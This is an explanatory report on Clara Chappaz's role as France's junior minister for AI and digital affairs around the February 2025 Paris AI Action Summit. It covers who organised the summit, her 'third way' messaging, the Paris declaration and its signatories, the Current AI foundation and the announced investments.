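# Clara Chappaz's role as minister in the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

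## What was the Paris summit, and what was Chappaz's job in it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron convened it and co-chaired it with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. It was part of an AI Action Week of scientific, cultural and business events that ran from 6 to 11 February. Clara Chappaz was then France's minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, a junior post at the economy ministry, and she spoke for the government about the summit before it opened and after it closed. She was not its organiser in the sense that official documents use the word, because Macron had given that task to a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, months before Chappaz entered the government.

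### Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris

The British government held the first meeting of the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's narrow aim was international action on the safety of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Paris was the third summit, according to Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a law firm's briefing.

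Bouverot told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 that Macron had decided to hold a summit in France more than a year earlier, after Bletchley Park (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). The name took longer to settle. On 18 July 2024 the economy ministry lent a budget adviser, Vincent Divry, to the general secretariat of a "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", a summit on AI safety (French Economy Ministry, *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier*, 2024). The next day, the host of the Washington AI Network podcast introduced Bouverot as the leader of "what they're calling an AI Action Summit" (*Episode 25*, 2024).

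The word "action" came with a new emphasis. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, argued in July 2024 that France had "deprioritized" the risks at the centre of the Bletchley meeting, misuse and loss of control of frontier systems, in favour of a vision built on openness and innovation. After the summit, *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, took "action" to mean adoption of AI and attributed the optimism to Macron himself. Chappaz may well have agreed with the new emphasis, but outside observers were writing about it before she joined the government.

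India co-chaired the plenary with Macron and also helped prepare the summit. According to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, India sat on the steering committee and in all five preparatory working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance.

### The five themes

Each working group, or "contact group", covered one theme and was led by one thematic envoy. According to the press kit, more than 700 people from governments, companies, research and campaign groups took part.

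- Public interest AI, under Martin Tisné. The worry here was that a small circle of private companies controls the technology. The group's answer was a shared platform for open datasets, models and tools that any country could use.
- The future of work, under Sana de Courcelles. Governments, employers, unions and academics looked at what AI does to jobs and working methods, and began to link up existing observatories so that they could measure it.
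- Innovation and culture, under Roxanne Varza. This group had to speed up the use of AI by organisations of every kind while defending copyright and payment for creative work, two aims that do not sit easily together.
- Trust in AI, under Guillaume Poupard. The business of Bletchley and Seoul continued here: safety and security, along with cyberattacks, malicious use and the manipulation of information. The group looked for open technical tools and common standards.
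- Global governance, under Henri Verdier. The organisers counted seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. They wanted to coordinate the existing initiatives and bring the absent countries in, without founding a single new body to replace them.

Safety, which the first meeting was named after, was now part of one of the five themes. The environment had no theme of its own, although one of the organisers' three aims for the whole summit was AI that uses less energy.

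These themes were almost certainly in place when Chappaz took office on 21 September 2024. The contact groups had been meeting since the summer, and the one on public interest AI since June. On 18 September several French and international institutions opened an online consultation on the summit's "key themes", with written contributions from experts and a debate for the public, according to *AI and Democracy*, a page of the civic platform Make.org. By 14 October a British minister, Feryal Clark, had listed all five tracks for Parliament and said that Britain belonged to every working group, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

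The press kit gives no date for the envoys' appointment. They led the groups, which were at work by the summer, so the envoys were probably at work by then too.

### Chappaz's two offices

Before joining the government, Chappaz was director of the French Tech mission, the state's office for promoting French start-ups. She held the post from November 2021 to September 2024, according to the declaration of interests she filed as a minister. Her employer there was the economy ministry.

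Macron appointed her secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital affairs on 21 September 2024, in the government of Michel Barnier. Secretary of state is the lowest rank in a French government, and her name comes last in the French government's *Décret du 21 septembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024). She worked under Patrick Hetzel, the minister for higher education and research. The post sounded more senior in coverage abroad, such as Digital Watch's *France appoints Clara Chappaz as first minister for AI and digitalisation*, which linked the new title to Macron's wish to make Paris a "city of AI" and to the summit planned for February.

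The French deputy Philippe Latombe criticised the arrangement in a written question of 8 October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. He complained that digital affairs now ranked last in the order of protocol. Earlier governments had put the subject in the economy ministry, and Latombe thought even that was too narrow. He argued that the move to the higher education ministry "drastically" reduced the minister's reach, and that the prominence of AI in her title suggested cybersecurity and other digital matters would come second.

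She held this first office for three months. After François Bayrou replaced Barnier, Chappaz became minister delegate on 23 December 2024, a junior minister under Éric Lombard at the economy ministry.

Chappaz's promotion from secretary of state to minister delegate changed little in law. Under the French government's *Décret du 23 décembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024), she could still attend the Council of Ministers, the president's cabinet meeting, only for business in her own field. That restriction had not stopped her from presenting the government's cybersecurity bill to the Council on 15 October 2024, when she was secretary of state. The promotion was not a special mark of favour before the summit either, because Barnier's government had five secretaries of state and Bayrou's, as first formed, had none, so any who stayed on had to move up. Thani Mohamed Soilihi,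 who dealt with French-speaking countries and international partnerships, received the same promotion on the same day.

The change of ministry probably mattered more. It returned digital policy to the economy ministry, where it had been under earlier governments, according to Latombe's question, and Lombard's own title now included "digital sovereignty". It also put Chappaz in the same ministry as the ministers for industry, energy and small business, which was useful because her work was increasingly about data centres and investment.

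A junior minister's powers come from a separate decree. The president issues it on a report from the prime minister and the senior minister concerned, as he did for the minister delegate for rural affairs in the French government's *Décret no 2024-985 du 7 novembre 2024* (2024). Chappaz had two such decrees. No. 2024-1005 of 7 November 2024 came nearly seven weeks after her appointment, and no. 2025-92 of 31 January 2025 came ten days before the summit opened. Both placed government departments at her disposal. This follows from HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025 relative à la mobilité professionnelle* (2025), in which France's public ethics authority barred her from working for those departments for three years after each office ended.

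The Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national* (2025), from the end of Chappaz's term, is a small example of how the shared authority worked on paper. Bayrou signed this decree of appointment to an advisory committee, Lombard countersigned it, and Chappaz countersigned below him.

The government set out what Chappaz's job covered when it finally answered Latombe on 11 March 2025. She was to support French and European technology companies and steer the policies for developing and deploying AI. She oversaw the application of the European Union's digital laws, including the Digital Markets Act for dominant platforms, the Digital Services Act for online content and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity. She was also responsible for the French law on online safety, the fight against cyberbullying, and help for people who struggle with digital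 services. The answer does not mention the summit, which had closed a month earlier.

That omission is only limited evidence that the summit was outside her standing brief, since Latombe had asked about regulation and resources, not the summit. Still, the answer describes her responsibilities at some length, and an event of that size would have been an obvious one to include if it had been part of that brief.

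She remained minister delegate until 5 October 2025, and later became France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI.

### Who did what

Macron decided to hold the summit, chose the person to prepare it and co-chaired it with Modi. In his speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he thanked the ministers present as a group and named neither Chappaz nor Bouverot, so the speech does not help rank the people below him.

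Bouverot's mandate is much clearer. Her full title in the Assembly's minutes is special envoy of the president "pour l'organisation" of the summit, and a Council of the EU paper describes her as "in charge of conducting the Summit's preparation" with the support of the five thematic envoys. She held the post by 19 July 2024, the date of the Washington AI Network interview. She probably held it earlier, because the organisers' press kit for the February events mentions a dedicated team that had been at work for almost a year. Bouverot also reported to an international steering committee, drawn from some 40 countries and international institutions, which met five times.

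A secretariat below her handled logistics and communication. Its secretary general was Chloé Goupille, a career diplomat and former deputy Europe adviser to Macron, according to CCFGB's *Chloé Goupille, Secretary General, Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Summit*. The foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of the various ministries. The summit was therefore a presidential and diplomatic operation, and neither of the two ministries in which Chappaz served led it.

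Other ministers had their own parts of the week. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, was to meet the members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group, on 9 February. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) refers readers to the culture ministry, headed by Rachida Dati, for the programme of the cultural weekend of 8 and 9 February. A forum on 11 February took place at Agnès Pannier-Runacher's ministry for the ecological transition, and officials prepared the press kit *Lancement d’une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025) for it.

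Chappaz's best-documented task before the summit was the smaller one of launching the "AI Convergence" challenges. She did so on 29 November 2024 with Bouverot and Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of the state investment plan France 2030. The French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024) describes the challenges as a way to promote projects that use AI to tackle hard technical problems or social questions. Bonnell's office ran the 35 challenges, and according to the French government's *France 2030* (2025), he presented the results on 10 February. Chappaz gave the programme a minister's backing at its launch, but it is unclear how much she did for it afterwards.

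Her more visible work was speaking for the summit. In mid-January she announced that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI would attend, and over the following weeks she told the press what the government hoped to gain from the two-day event. In one article, Maddyness, a news site on start-ups, called Bouverot the summit's "chief coordinator" and Chappaz its "official government representative" under Bayrou. The second label describes Chappaz's work well enough, but it is a journalist's phrase, and the decrees that appointed her contain no such title.

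Her own account is consistent with this. The Assembly's foreign affairs committee had invited Bouverot to speak about the preparations, whereas Chappaz appeared before it on 18 March 2025, five weeks after the summit. In her opening statement, recorded in the second Assemblée nationale *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), Chappaz recalled trips abroad before the summit, when researchers, entrepreneurs and members of other governments had told her they wanted to rally to the French vision of AI. Like a minister speaking for a government, she said that "we" wanted a very broad summit, open to countries that build no models of their own. She did not claim to have drawn up the guest list or the programme herself.

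Bouverot was in charge of preparing the summit, and had been for at least two months when Chappaz arrived, so Chappaz was not its organiser in that sense. The press kit's list of contributors includes Bouverot, the thematic envoys, the secretariat and the foreign ministry, but not Chappaz. It also credits "a number of French ministries" with active work on the content and the programme, but doesn't specify what each one did. Chappaz's staff may therefore have shaped more of the summit than the documents credit to her, most plausibly on the business side, where her years at French Tech would have been useful.

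## What did Chappaz say the summit was for before it opened?

Chappaz described the summit's purpose in several ways before it opened. To journalists in San Francisco, she said it was about the common good and fair access to AI. To a French start-up site, she talked about contracts and investment as well as diplomacy. In a statement shortly before the opening, she put France's standing first. She presented much of this as a "third way", a French and European approach to AI distinct from the American and Chinese ones.

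### October 2024 to January 2025

Chappaz was already using the phrase in an interview with the news agency AFP in her first months in office, no earlier than October 2024. According to the trade site Tom Travel, which summarised the interview, she wanted to make France "a great AI power" without competing directly with the United States, and proposed a third way of "ethics, frugality and inclusivity". She had also posted a roadmap on LinkedIn with four goals, which covered AI, start-ups, online safety and digital inclusion. The summit was not one of them, and Tom Travel mentioned it only at the end of its article, as an event she would take part in.

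At ai-Pulse, an AI conference in Paris, Chappaz placed the third way between a market-driven American approach and a state-controlled Chinese one, according to French Tech Journal's *ai-Pulse 2024*. She probably spoke around the time of the American presidential election of 5 November, since she warned that Europe could not leave its future to "swing state voters". She said the summit would differ from the British one by focusing on concrete action and bringing "everyone to the table", so that a few countries or companies did not take most of the value. She supported the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, but wanted every member state to apply it in the same way.

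In November 2024 Chappaz visited San Francisco to meet technology companies and attend events around the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study the risks of AI. But she told journalists at a breakfast there on 21 November that if heads of government "only talk about safety, we're missing the point", according to Axios' *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (2024). She wanted the summit to cover fair access to the technology and its environmental impact as well. When the journalists asked whether Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would come, she said everyone would be invited but she could not predict more than that. The next day she was due to discuss AI governance and the summit in public at Berkeley, according to Bay Area Science's *A Conversation with Minister Clara Chappaz on the Future of AI Governance*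 (2024).

In her statement of 29 November, for the launch of the "AI Convergence" challenges, she gave a different reason for the third way: it would lead to wider use of AI. According to the French government, she said that she, the president and the prime minister wanted AI to be ethical, sustainable, inclusive and trustworthy, and that only "under these conditions" would French society, companies and public offices fully adopt it. Only the French version, the government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), includes her closing remark that the challenges would help to build this trust.

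Bonnell and Bouverot presented the winners of the challenges on 12 December without Chappaz, in another French government release, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The launch had promised the winners visibility at the summit. The French government's *France 2030 & IA* (2025) lists five short presentations for them on the central stage of the Grand Palais and eight at the business day, along with several stands.

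After a cabinet meeting on a Wednesday in mid-January, probably the 15th, Chappaz said that India would co-chair the summit and began to name guests. Modern Ghana's *India to co-chair Paris AI summit in February* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral AI, and two Nobel laureates, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Maddyness adds executives from Aleph Alpha, Accenture, Mozilla and Signal.

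These were people from business and research. News about governments came largely from the Élysée, the president's office, which promised "very high level" representatives of the United States and China and said it was in talks about hosting DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to an AFP preview carried by VOA. By 4 February, the American guest had been identified as Vice President JD Vance, as Rojas (2025) reported in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*.

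Chappaz personally invited five start-ups to the summit on 17 January, after they showed her their work at Loria, a computer science laboratory near Nancy, according to La Semaine's *Pourquoi la ministre Clara Chappaz était à Nancy ?* (2025). One of them, Aprex Solutions, was not among the December winners of the "AI Convergence" challenges, but the February programme lists its software, which helps operators refuel a nuclear reactor, on the challenges' stand at the business day. Her invitation may have led to its inclusion, although other newcomers joined the programme too.

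### Three aims

Chappaz gave her fullest account of the summit's purpose in the interview with Maddyness, in late January or the first days of February. She named three aims for the summit and the week around it, and tied each to particular events.

The summit was to pursue its societal and cultural aim mainly during the public weekend of 8 and 9 February. The National Library was to hold round tables and workshops, and the Conciergerie, a former royal palace and prison, was to host art installations and masterclasses. Chappaz said that "one in two people in France has doubts about AI" and that the summit could show them what AI might bring to their lives. She cited no survey for the figure. The remark fits her November statement, in which trust comes before adoption, but it implies that people doubt AI mostly because they are unfamiliar with it. People who doubt AI because they fear for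 their jobs, for example, might doubt it more after a good demonstration. She did attend at least one event about the public's role in decisions. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) records her presence on 7 February at "IA : la voie citoyenne", a day of debates on how to make AI more democratic.

Chappaz said two events would serve the summit's economic aim. At the Grand Palais on 10 February, selected French companies would meet researchers, heads of state and other decision-makers. She confirmed that these companies included Mistral AI, the business-planning software company Pigment and the health insurer Alan. The second event was a business day on 11 February at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, where the organisers expected more than 3,000 participants, from start-ups to large corporations.

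Chappaz said the summit would give companies a chance to show their best work, and that "the best way to support them is by giving them contracts". She did not explain why, but a contract brings a young company revenue and a customer it can show to the next one, which a grant does not. Her emphasis on contracts also followed from her autumn roadmap, which listed public and private purchasing among the ways to help start-ups, at a time when Barnier's budget had worried their founders. She did not say who should sign the contracts or how many the government hoped for. Contracts were only one part of her policy for start-ups, as she had also talked in San Francisco about capital and about getting French pension funds and insurers to invest.

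"Technology has never been this political," Chappaz told Maddyness. The summit's diplomatic aim was for heads of state and government to discuss common strategies for AI, mainly at the plenary session on 11 February at the Grand Palais.

She did not rank the three aims in that interview, but she did in a statement that Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, quoted in its preview of the summit. She said the event would "before anything else" demonstrate France's leadership and attractiveness in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the emphasis in San Francisco on the common good. Most host countries want both, but a foreign government that read the Sifted quotation could reasonably wonder whether it was coming to Paris to work with France or to watch France promote itself.

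### The "third way" as an argument

In the Maddyness interview, Chappaz explained the third way by saying that AI "reflects different worldviews". She described the French and European view as one of AI that serves everyone and is not controlled by a few players. She said this view "resonates with many countries, particularly those in the Global South", and that the summit was an opportunity "to bring them on board".

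Chappaz gave no example of an AI system that reflects a worldview. Bouverot gave one on 5 February, when she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that DeepSeek's model can give slanted answers to some political questions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). That example makes Chappaz's claim plausible, although a slant in one chatbot is much narrower than a national approach to AI.

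Chappaz said more about control of AI by a few, mainly in the ai-Pulse speech, where she argued that if Europe depends on American technology, American elections help to decide its future. This is a good argument for having European AI companies, but a weaker one for AI that serves everyone, because a handful of strong European companies would address that dependence just as well. She was still making the complaint in 2026, after the New Delhi summit, when she spoke of "a handful of states and companies" that hold the keys to AI in Fondation France-Asie's *Reflections on the New Delhi AI Impact Summit*.

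Chappaz named no country to support her claim about the Global South. The best evidence for it is India's role as co-chair, but even that is uncertain. CEPA, a Washington think tank, called Modi's enthusiasm for the third way "an open question" and expected his meeting with Trump to strongly affect it. The organisers counted 119 countries outside every major AI initiative, but that doesn't show that those countries would side with France if they were included.

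She argued least for her last claim, that the summit could win these countries over. She called the summit an event "where we can make important decisions", but did not say which decision would give a poorer country a reason to join. The French AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired had more concrete ideas. It had recommended a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world AI organisation to set binding standards, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Chappaz mentioned neither in the interview. The nearest thing to an offer was the planned foundation for open-source AI, meaning AI whose components anyone may reuse.

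Little of the argument was new in French policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced Macron's promotion of openness in AI to at least 2018, and described openness as France's response to the market concentration that keeps out challengers to big American companies. Chappaz also credited the president when she said in November that "we" aimed to open a third way.

Bouverot used the same phrase on 5 February, but her third way was more technical and consisted of smaller open-source models focused on specific uses. Engineers can test her claim that such models need less computing power and therefore less energy, whereas Chappaz's version is mostly about values and control. The two versions are fairly compatible, because many more companies and countries can run good models if they are small and free to reuse. Bouverot came close to saying this when she described open source as a cheaper route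 for new entrants.

Chappaz and Bouverot differed more in emphasis than in policy. Chappaz promised announcements on France's capacity to train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Bouverot also wanted more computing power for France, but denied that the country needed an infinite amount.

### Stargate and DeepSeek

Two events in January changed the context for the summit. On 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI over four years, two days after China announced its own AI investment fund, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). The Chinese start-up DeepSeek then drew worldwide attention with a model that reportedly rivalled ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost.

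Chappaz took both DeepSeek and Stargate as signs that the race was "just beginning". "We must not fall into fatalism," she told Maddyness, because "nothing is set in stone". DeepSeek supports that reading, since a newcomer had apparently caught up cheaply. Stargate is evidence against it. If winning the race takes $500 billion, France has fairly good grounds for fatalism, and Chappaz did not address that possibility in the interview.

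Bouverot drew a narrower lesson, based only on DeepSeek, that open source offers new companies a more competitive and economical path. But at the same hearing, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, said that DeepSeek was not purely open source because the company had not published all its data. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that the company's stated costs were probably too low. New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption*, published on 6 February 2025, argued that the Chinese model had upset the summit's agenda and called basic assumptions about digital sovereignty into question.

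On 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron responded to Stargate by announcing on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years, which he called the French equivalent, as Piquard reported in Le Monde. This was quite different from what Chappaz had told AFP in the autumn about avoiding a head-on contest with the United States.

### What she promised

Chappaz had told Maddyness that the summit would be "a great occasion to announce investment projects", and the €109 billion announced bore this out. She afterwards cited the sum to deputies as an achievement, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. The government later specified, in its answer to a written question by the deputy Christelle D'Intorni, that the money was to come from private companies. Chappaz had promised only announcements, which give little indication of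 how much the companies would go on to spend.

Other expectations in the Maddyness article are not clearly Chappaz's. The site wrote, without quoting her, that over 100 heads of state would attend. Piquard expected several dozen, and Axios had written in November of "dozens of world leaders". Maddyness also wrote that a global charter on sustainable AI "might" come out of the summit.

The foundation is the easiest promise to check because it came with figures. The government planned to raise €2.5 billion over five years, including €500 million in 2025, and the foundation might be based in Paris. The chairman of the Assembly committee attributed the same five-year total to Bouverot on 5 February, so the figure was not Chappaz's alone. The idea also predated Chappaz's appointment, since the commission that Bouverot co-chaired had already recommended a €500 million international fund for public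 interest AI.

The foundation's purpose was less settled. Maddyness reported Chappaz as saying that it would develop and promote open-source models, whereas Bouverot told the deputies that it would support databases and open-source tools. Training competitive models can take up most of a €500 million budget, while datasets and tools cost far less, so the foundation's first-year money would have covered much more of the work Bouverot described than of the work Chappaz described.

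## What happened on 10 and 11 February, and how did Chappaz defend the results?

The summit opened at the Grand Palais on 10 February with a day of talks and demonstrations, and heads of state and government met there the next day. By the end, 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission had signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. On 18 March, Chappaz told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the summit had been "an immense success". She had good evidence for this on attendance and investment, but she overstated what the declaration contained and did not say who would control the data centres that foreign investors had promised to build.

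### The forum on 10 February

Bouverot told deputies the week before the summit that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come, according to the Assemblée nationale. She was to open the summit on Monday morning with Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025). Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported that Bouverot said at the opening ceremony it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world".

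For the rest of the day, governments, companies, researchers, campaign groups and artists held discussions in several parts of the building. French start-ups showed their work, including the medical booking service Doctolib and the quantum computing companies Pasqal and Quandela. Project Syndicate, a publisher of commentary, planned a broadcast from the summit, with a keynote by the Czech president, Petr Pavel, and a panel on whether private investment in AI would serve the public.

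Chappaz spoke to AFP that day and emphasised France's "considerable advantages" in developing AI, according to *AI summit*, the agency's description of its video. But with the United States and China dominating the field, she said, "there's a race of values, a race of civilisational models", and France was looking for partners in it. Before the summit she had given a milder version of the third way, saying that AI "reflects different worldviews", which can coexist without any of them losing. It is unclear whether she also spoke in any session of the forum.

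Macron closed the day with a speech that was largely a pitch to investors. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, mostly thanks to nuclear power. He contrasted the "drill, baby, drill" of his "good friend" across the ocean with France's "plug, baby, plug". Macron also urged European companies to buy European technology, and said that Peugeot and Citroën had finalised an agreement with Mistral AI that day. Chappaz had called such contracts the best support for start-ups.

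### The plenary and the business day on 11 February

Macron, Modi, Vance, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and United Nations secretary-general António Guterres spoke at the Grand Palais on Tuesday. Chappaz's best-documented part in the plenary was welcoming Vance to the building with Barrot, the foreign minister. A photograph in AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* shows the welcome, with a caption that describes her as a "French businesswoman".

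Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He complained that Europe's Digital Services Act made companies police "so-called misinformation" and that its data protection law, the GDPR, burdened small firms with legal costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He added that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the *Spectator*'s transcript.

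Vance also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". According to the German broadcaster DW, he left after his own speech and missed Macron's closing address, in which the president agreed that Europe should cut red tape but argued that AI needed rules if people were to trust it. Von der Leyen also promised to cut red tape and announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI across Europe.

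The business day at Station F was closer to Chappaz's own work. The state investment bank Bpifrance, the trade bodies France Digitale and Numeum, and Station F ran the events, with support from the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the French Tech mission, which Chappaz had once run. The programme included company stands, talks on AI in different industries, sessions for investors, and business meetings meant to lead to contracts with start-ups. In the French government's announcement, Chappaz said that concrete applications would have the most prominent place, and that she especially had the French Tech start-ups in mind. She credited the event to a "collective dynamic" among businesses. Some 4,200 people came, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The number of contracts they signed is unknown.

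### Who came

Modi led the Indian delegation and Vance the American one. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special envoy. Von der Leyen was due to bring two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, according to Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025). Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, also attended. The United Kingdom took part and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, but not the declaration.

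AP's report and photographs confirm that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google attended. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, appears in the same AFP video as Chappaz. Chappaz had announced in January that the heads of Anthropic and Mistral AI would attend. The French Foreign Ministry lists both companies among those at the business day but doesn't say who represented them.

The declaration's first sentence refers to participants "from over 100 countries", which includes everyone at the summit, such as researchers, companies and campaigners. The foreign ministry counted only 28 heads of state and government, along with 468 company leaders and 500 representatives of civil society. Maddyness had predicted more than 100 heads of state, probably because it mistook the number of countries for the number of leaders.

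### The Paris declaration and its signatories

The declaration is a short text about civilian AI that does not create a regulator or set deadlines. It lists six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and international cooperation. It also welcomes projects such as an International Energy Agency observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

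Governments had settled the text before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states finished voting to endorse it, as a non-binding instrument, at 19:09 on 6 February. A version circulated the next day, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of countries. The leaders in Paris therefore had little left to negotiate, but they still had to decide whether to sign.

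The number of signatories is confusing because the Élysée published two different lists dated 11 February. Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries. It counts Estonia twice and includes the United Nations, the Paris university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), looks like a corrected list. It adds Cambodia, removes the duplicate entry for Estonia and keeps only governments and two regional bodies, for a total of 60.

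That total then grew. Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the Élysée had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61 countries and the same two regional bodies, and by May the French Foreign Ministry counted 64 countries and organisations. At Chappaz's hearing, the chair, Laetitia Saint-Paul, correctly spoke of about sixty countries. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, spoke of about a hundred, probably confusing the countries represented with those that signed. Chappaz answered Calvez's question, which was about culture, without correcting the figure.

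She was less accurate about the declaration's content. According to the Assemblée nationale, she told the committee that it aimed "to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive areas". The text contains no such rule, never mentions algorithms and names no sensitive areas. It also does not cover military uses, which are perhaps the most sensitive. She also said the summit had produced a consensus on principles, which is fair for the countries that signed, though those principles were very general.

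The list of signatories also fits badly with Chappaz's idea of a race between civilisational models. China signed the statement, although she had presented its model as one of the two that France wanted an alternative to, while Britain, a democracy and a close partner of France, did not sign. A statement that both France and China can accept is useful diplomatically, but it can't contain much that is distinctive to the French vision.

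### Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Current AI, the foundation that Chappaz had promised before the summit, started with $400 million, according to its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Chappaz told the deputies it was €400 million, and the French Foreign Ministry gave the same figure in May. The error is small, since $400 million was worth about €386 million at the exchange rate used in the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), which converted €200 billion to about $207 billion.

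The gap between the $400 million and the original target matters more. Maddyness had reported a plan to raise €500 million in 2025 and €2.5 billion over five years. The foundation started with a little over three-quarters of the 2025 target and about 15% of the five-year target. If the $400 million was meant for one year, this was a good start, with ten months left to raise the rest, but the launch statement gives no period. Chappaz did not mention the earlier target at the hearing.

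The money came from the French government, other governments, philanthropies such as the MacArthur and Ford foundations, and companies including Google and Salesforce. Google's funding is a little awkward for a project meant to reduce a few large companies' control over AI, though it may be hard to raise that much money without them.

Sources disagree about how many governments backed Current AI. Its launch statement names nine, including France. The declaration also names nine founding members of the public interest AI platform, but lists India instead of Switzerland. Together the lists name ten, matching the foreign ministry's figure. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) gives eleven and includes Slovakia, perhaps a mistake for Slovenia. The ten signed a charter of support, which is not necessarily a promise of money.

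Current AI says its work is to open up datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's effects on society and the environment. This is closer to what Bouverot described before the summit than to Chappaz's foundation for developing open models. By March, Chappaz had moved closer to Bouverot's description and spoke of funding "the tools needed" to develop such models.

Pannier-Runacher's ministry, not Chappaz, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with two UN agencies, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, and Pannier-Runacher was to open the ministry's forum on 11 February, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *Forum pour l'IA durable*. The coalition began with 91 partners, according to the ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). By May it had nearly 140, and its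 members had drawn up a roadmap for common standards on measuring AI's environmental impact.

Chappaz told the committee that the coalition would encourage smaller models and help reduce AI's carbon footprint. It may do so by spreading research and standards, but the launch statement contains no target for energy or emissions. The founding members include Nvidia, IBM and Mistral AI, but not Google, Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI, which are among the companies that could save the most electricity.

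### The €109 billion and Le Gall's objection

Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment on television the evening before, and he told the audience at the Grand Palais that investors would confirm it over the two days. MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, accounted for up to €50 billion, for a campus with a data centre of up to one gigawatt. Amazon promised €6 billion. Chappaz also mentioned the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack, and one of the data centres was to be Mistral AI's, according to Piquard in *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*. The European Union separately announced €200 billion. Chappaz told the deputies that €50 billion of that would be public money, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

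Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing deputy, objected at the hearing that the Emirati campus would have one gigawatt of power and Stargate's data centre five. Chappaz replied that the French projects added up to three or four gigawatts, the same order of magnitude as Stargate after adjusting for the size of the two countries. She was roughly right. The American economy is about nine times as large as the French one and the population about five times, so €109 billion is proportionally at least as much as Stargate's $500 billion. But Stargate is a single project with a four-year timetable, whereas the French figure is the sum of many companies' plans for "the years to come". France also seems to have enough electricity, since four gigawatts running all year would use about 35 terawatt-hours, well under half of what it had exported.

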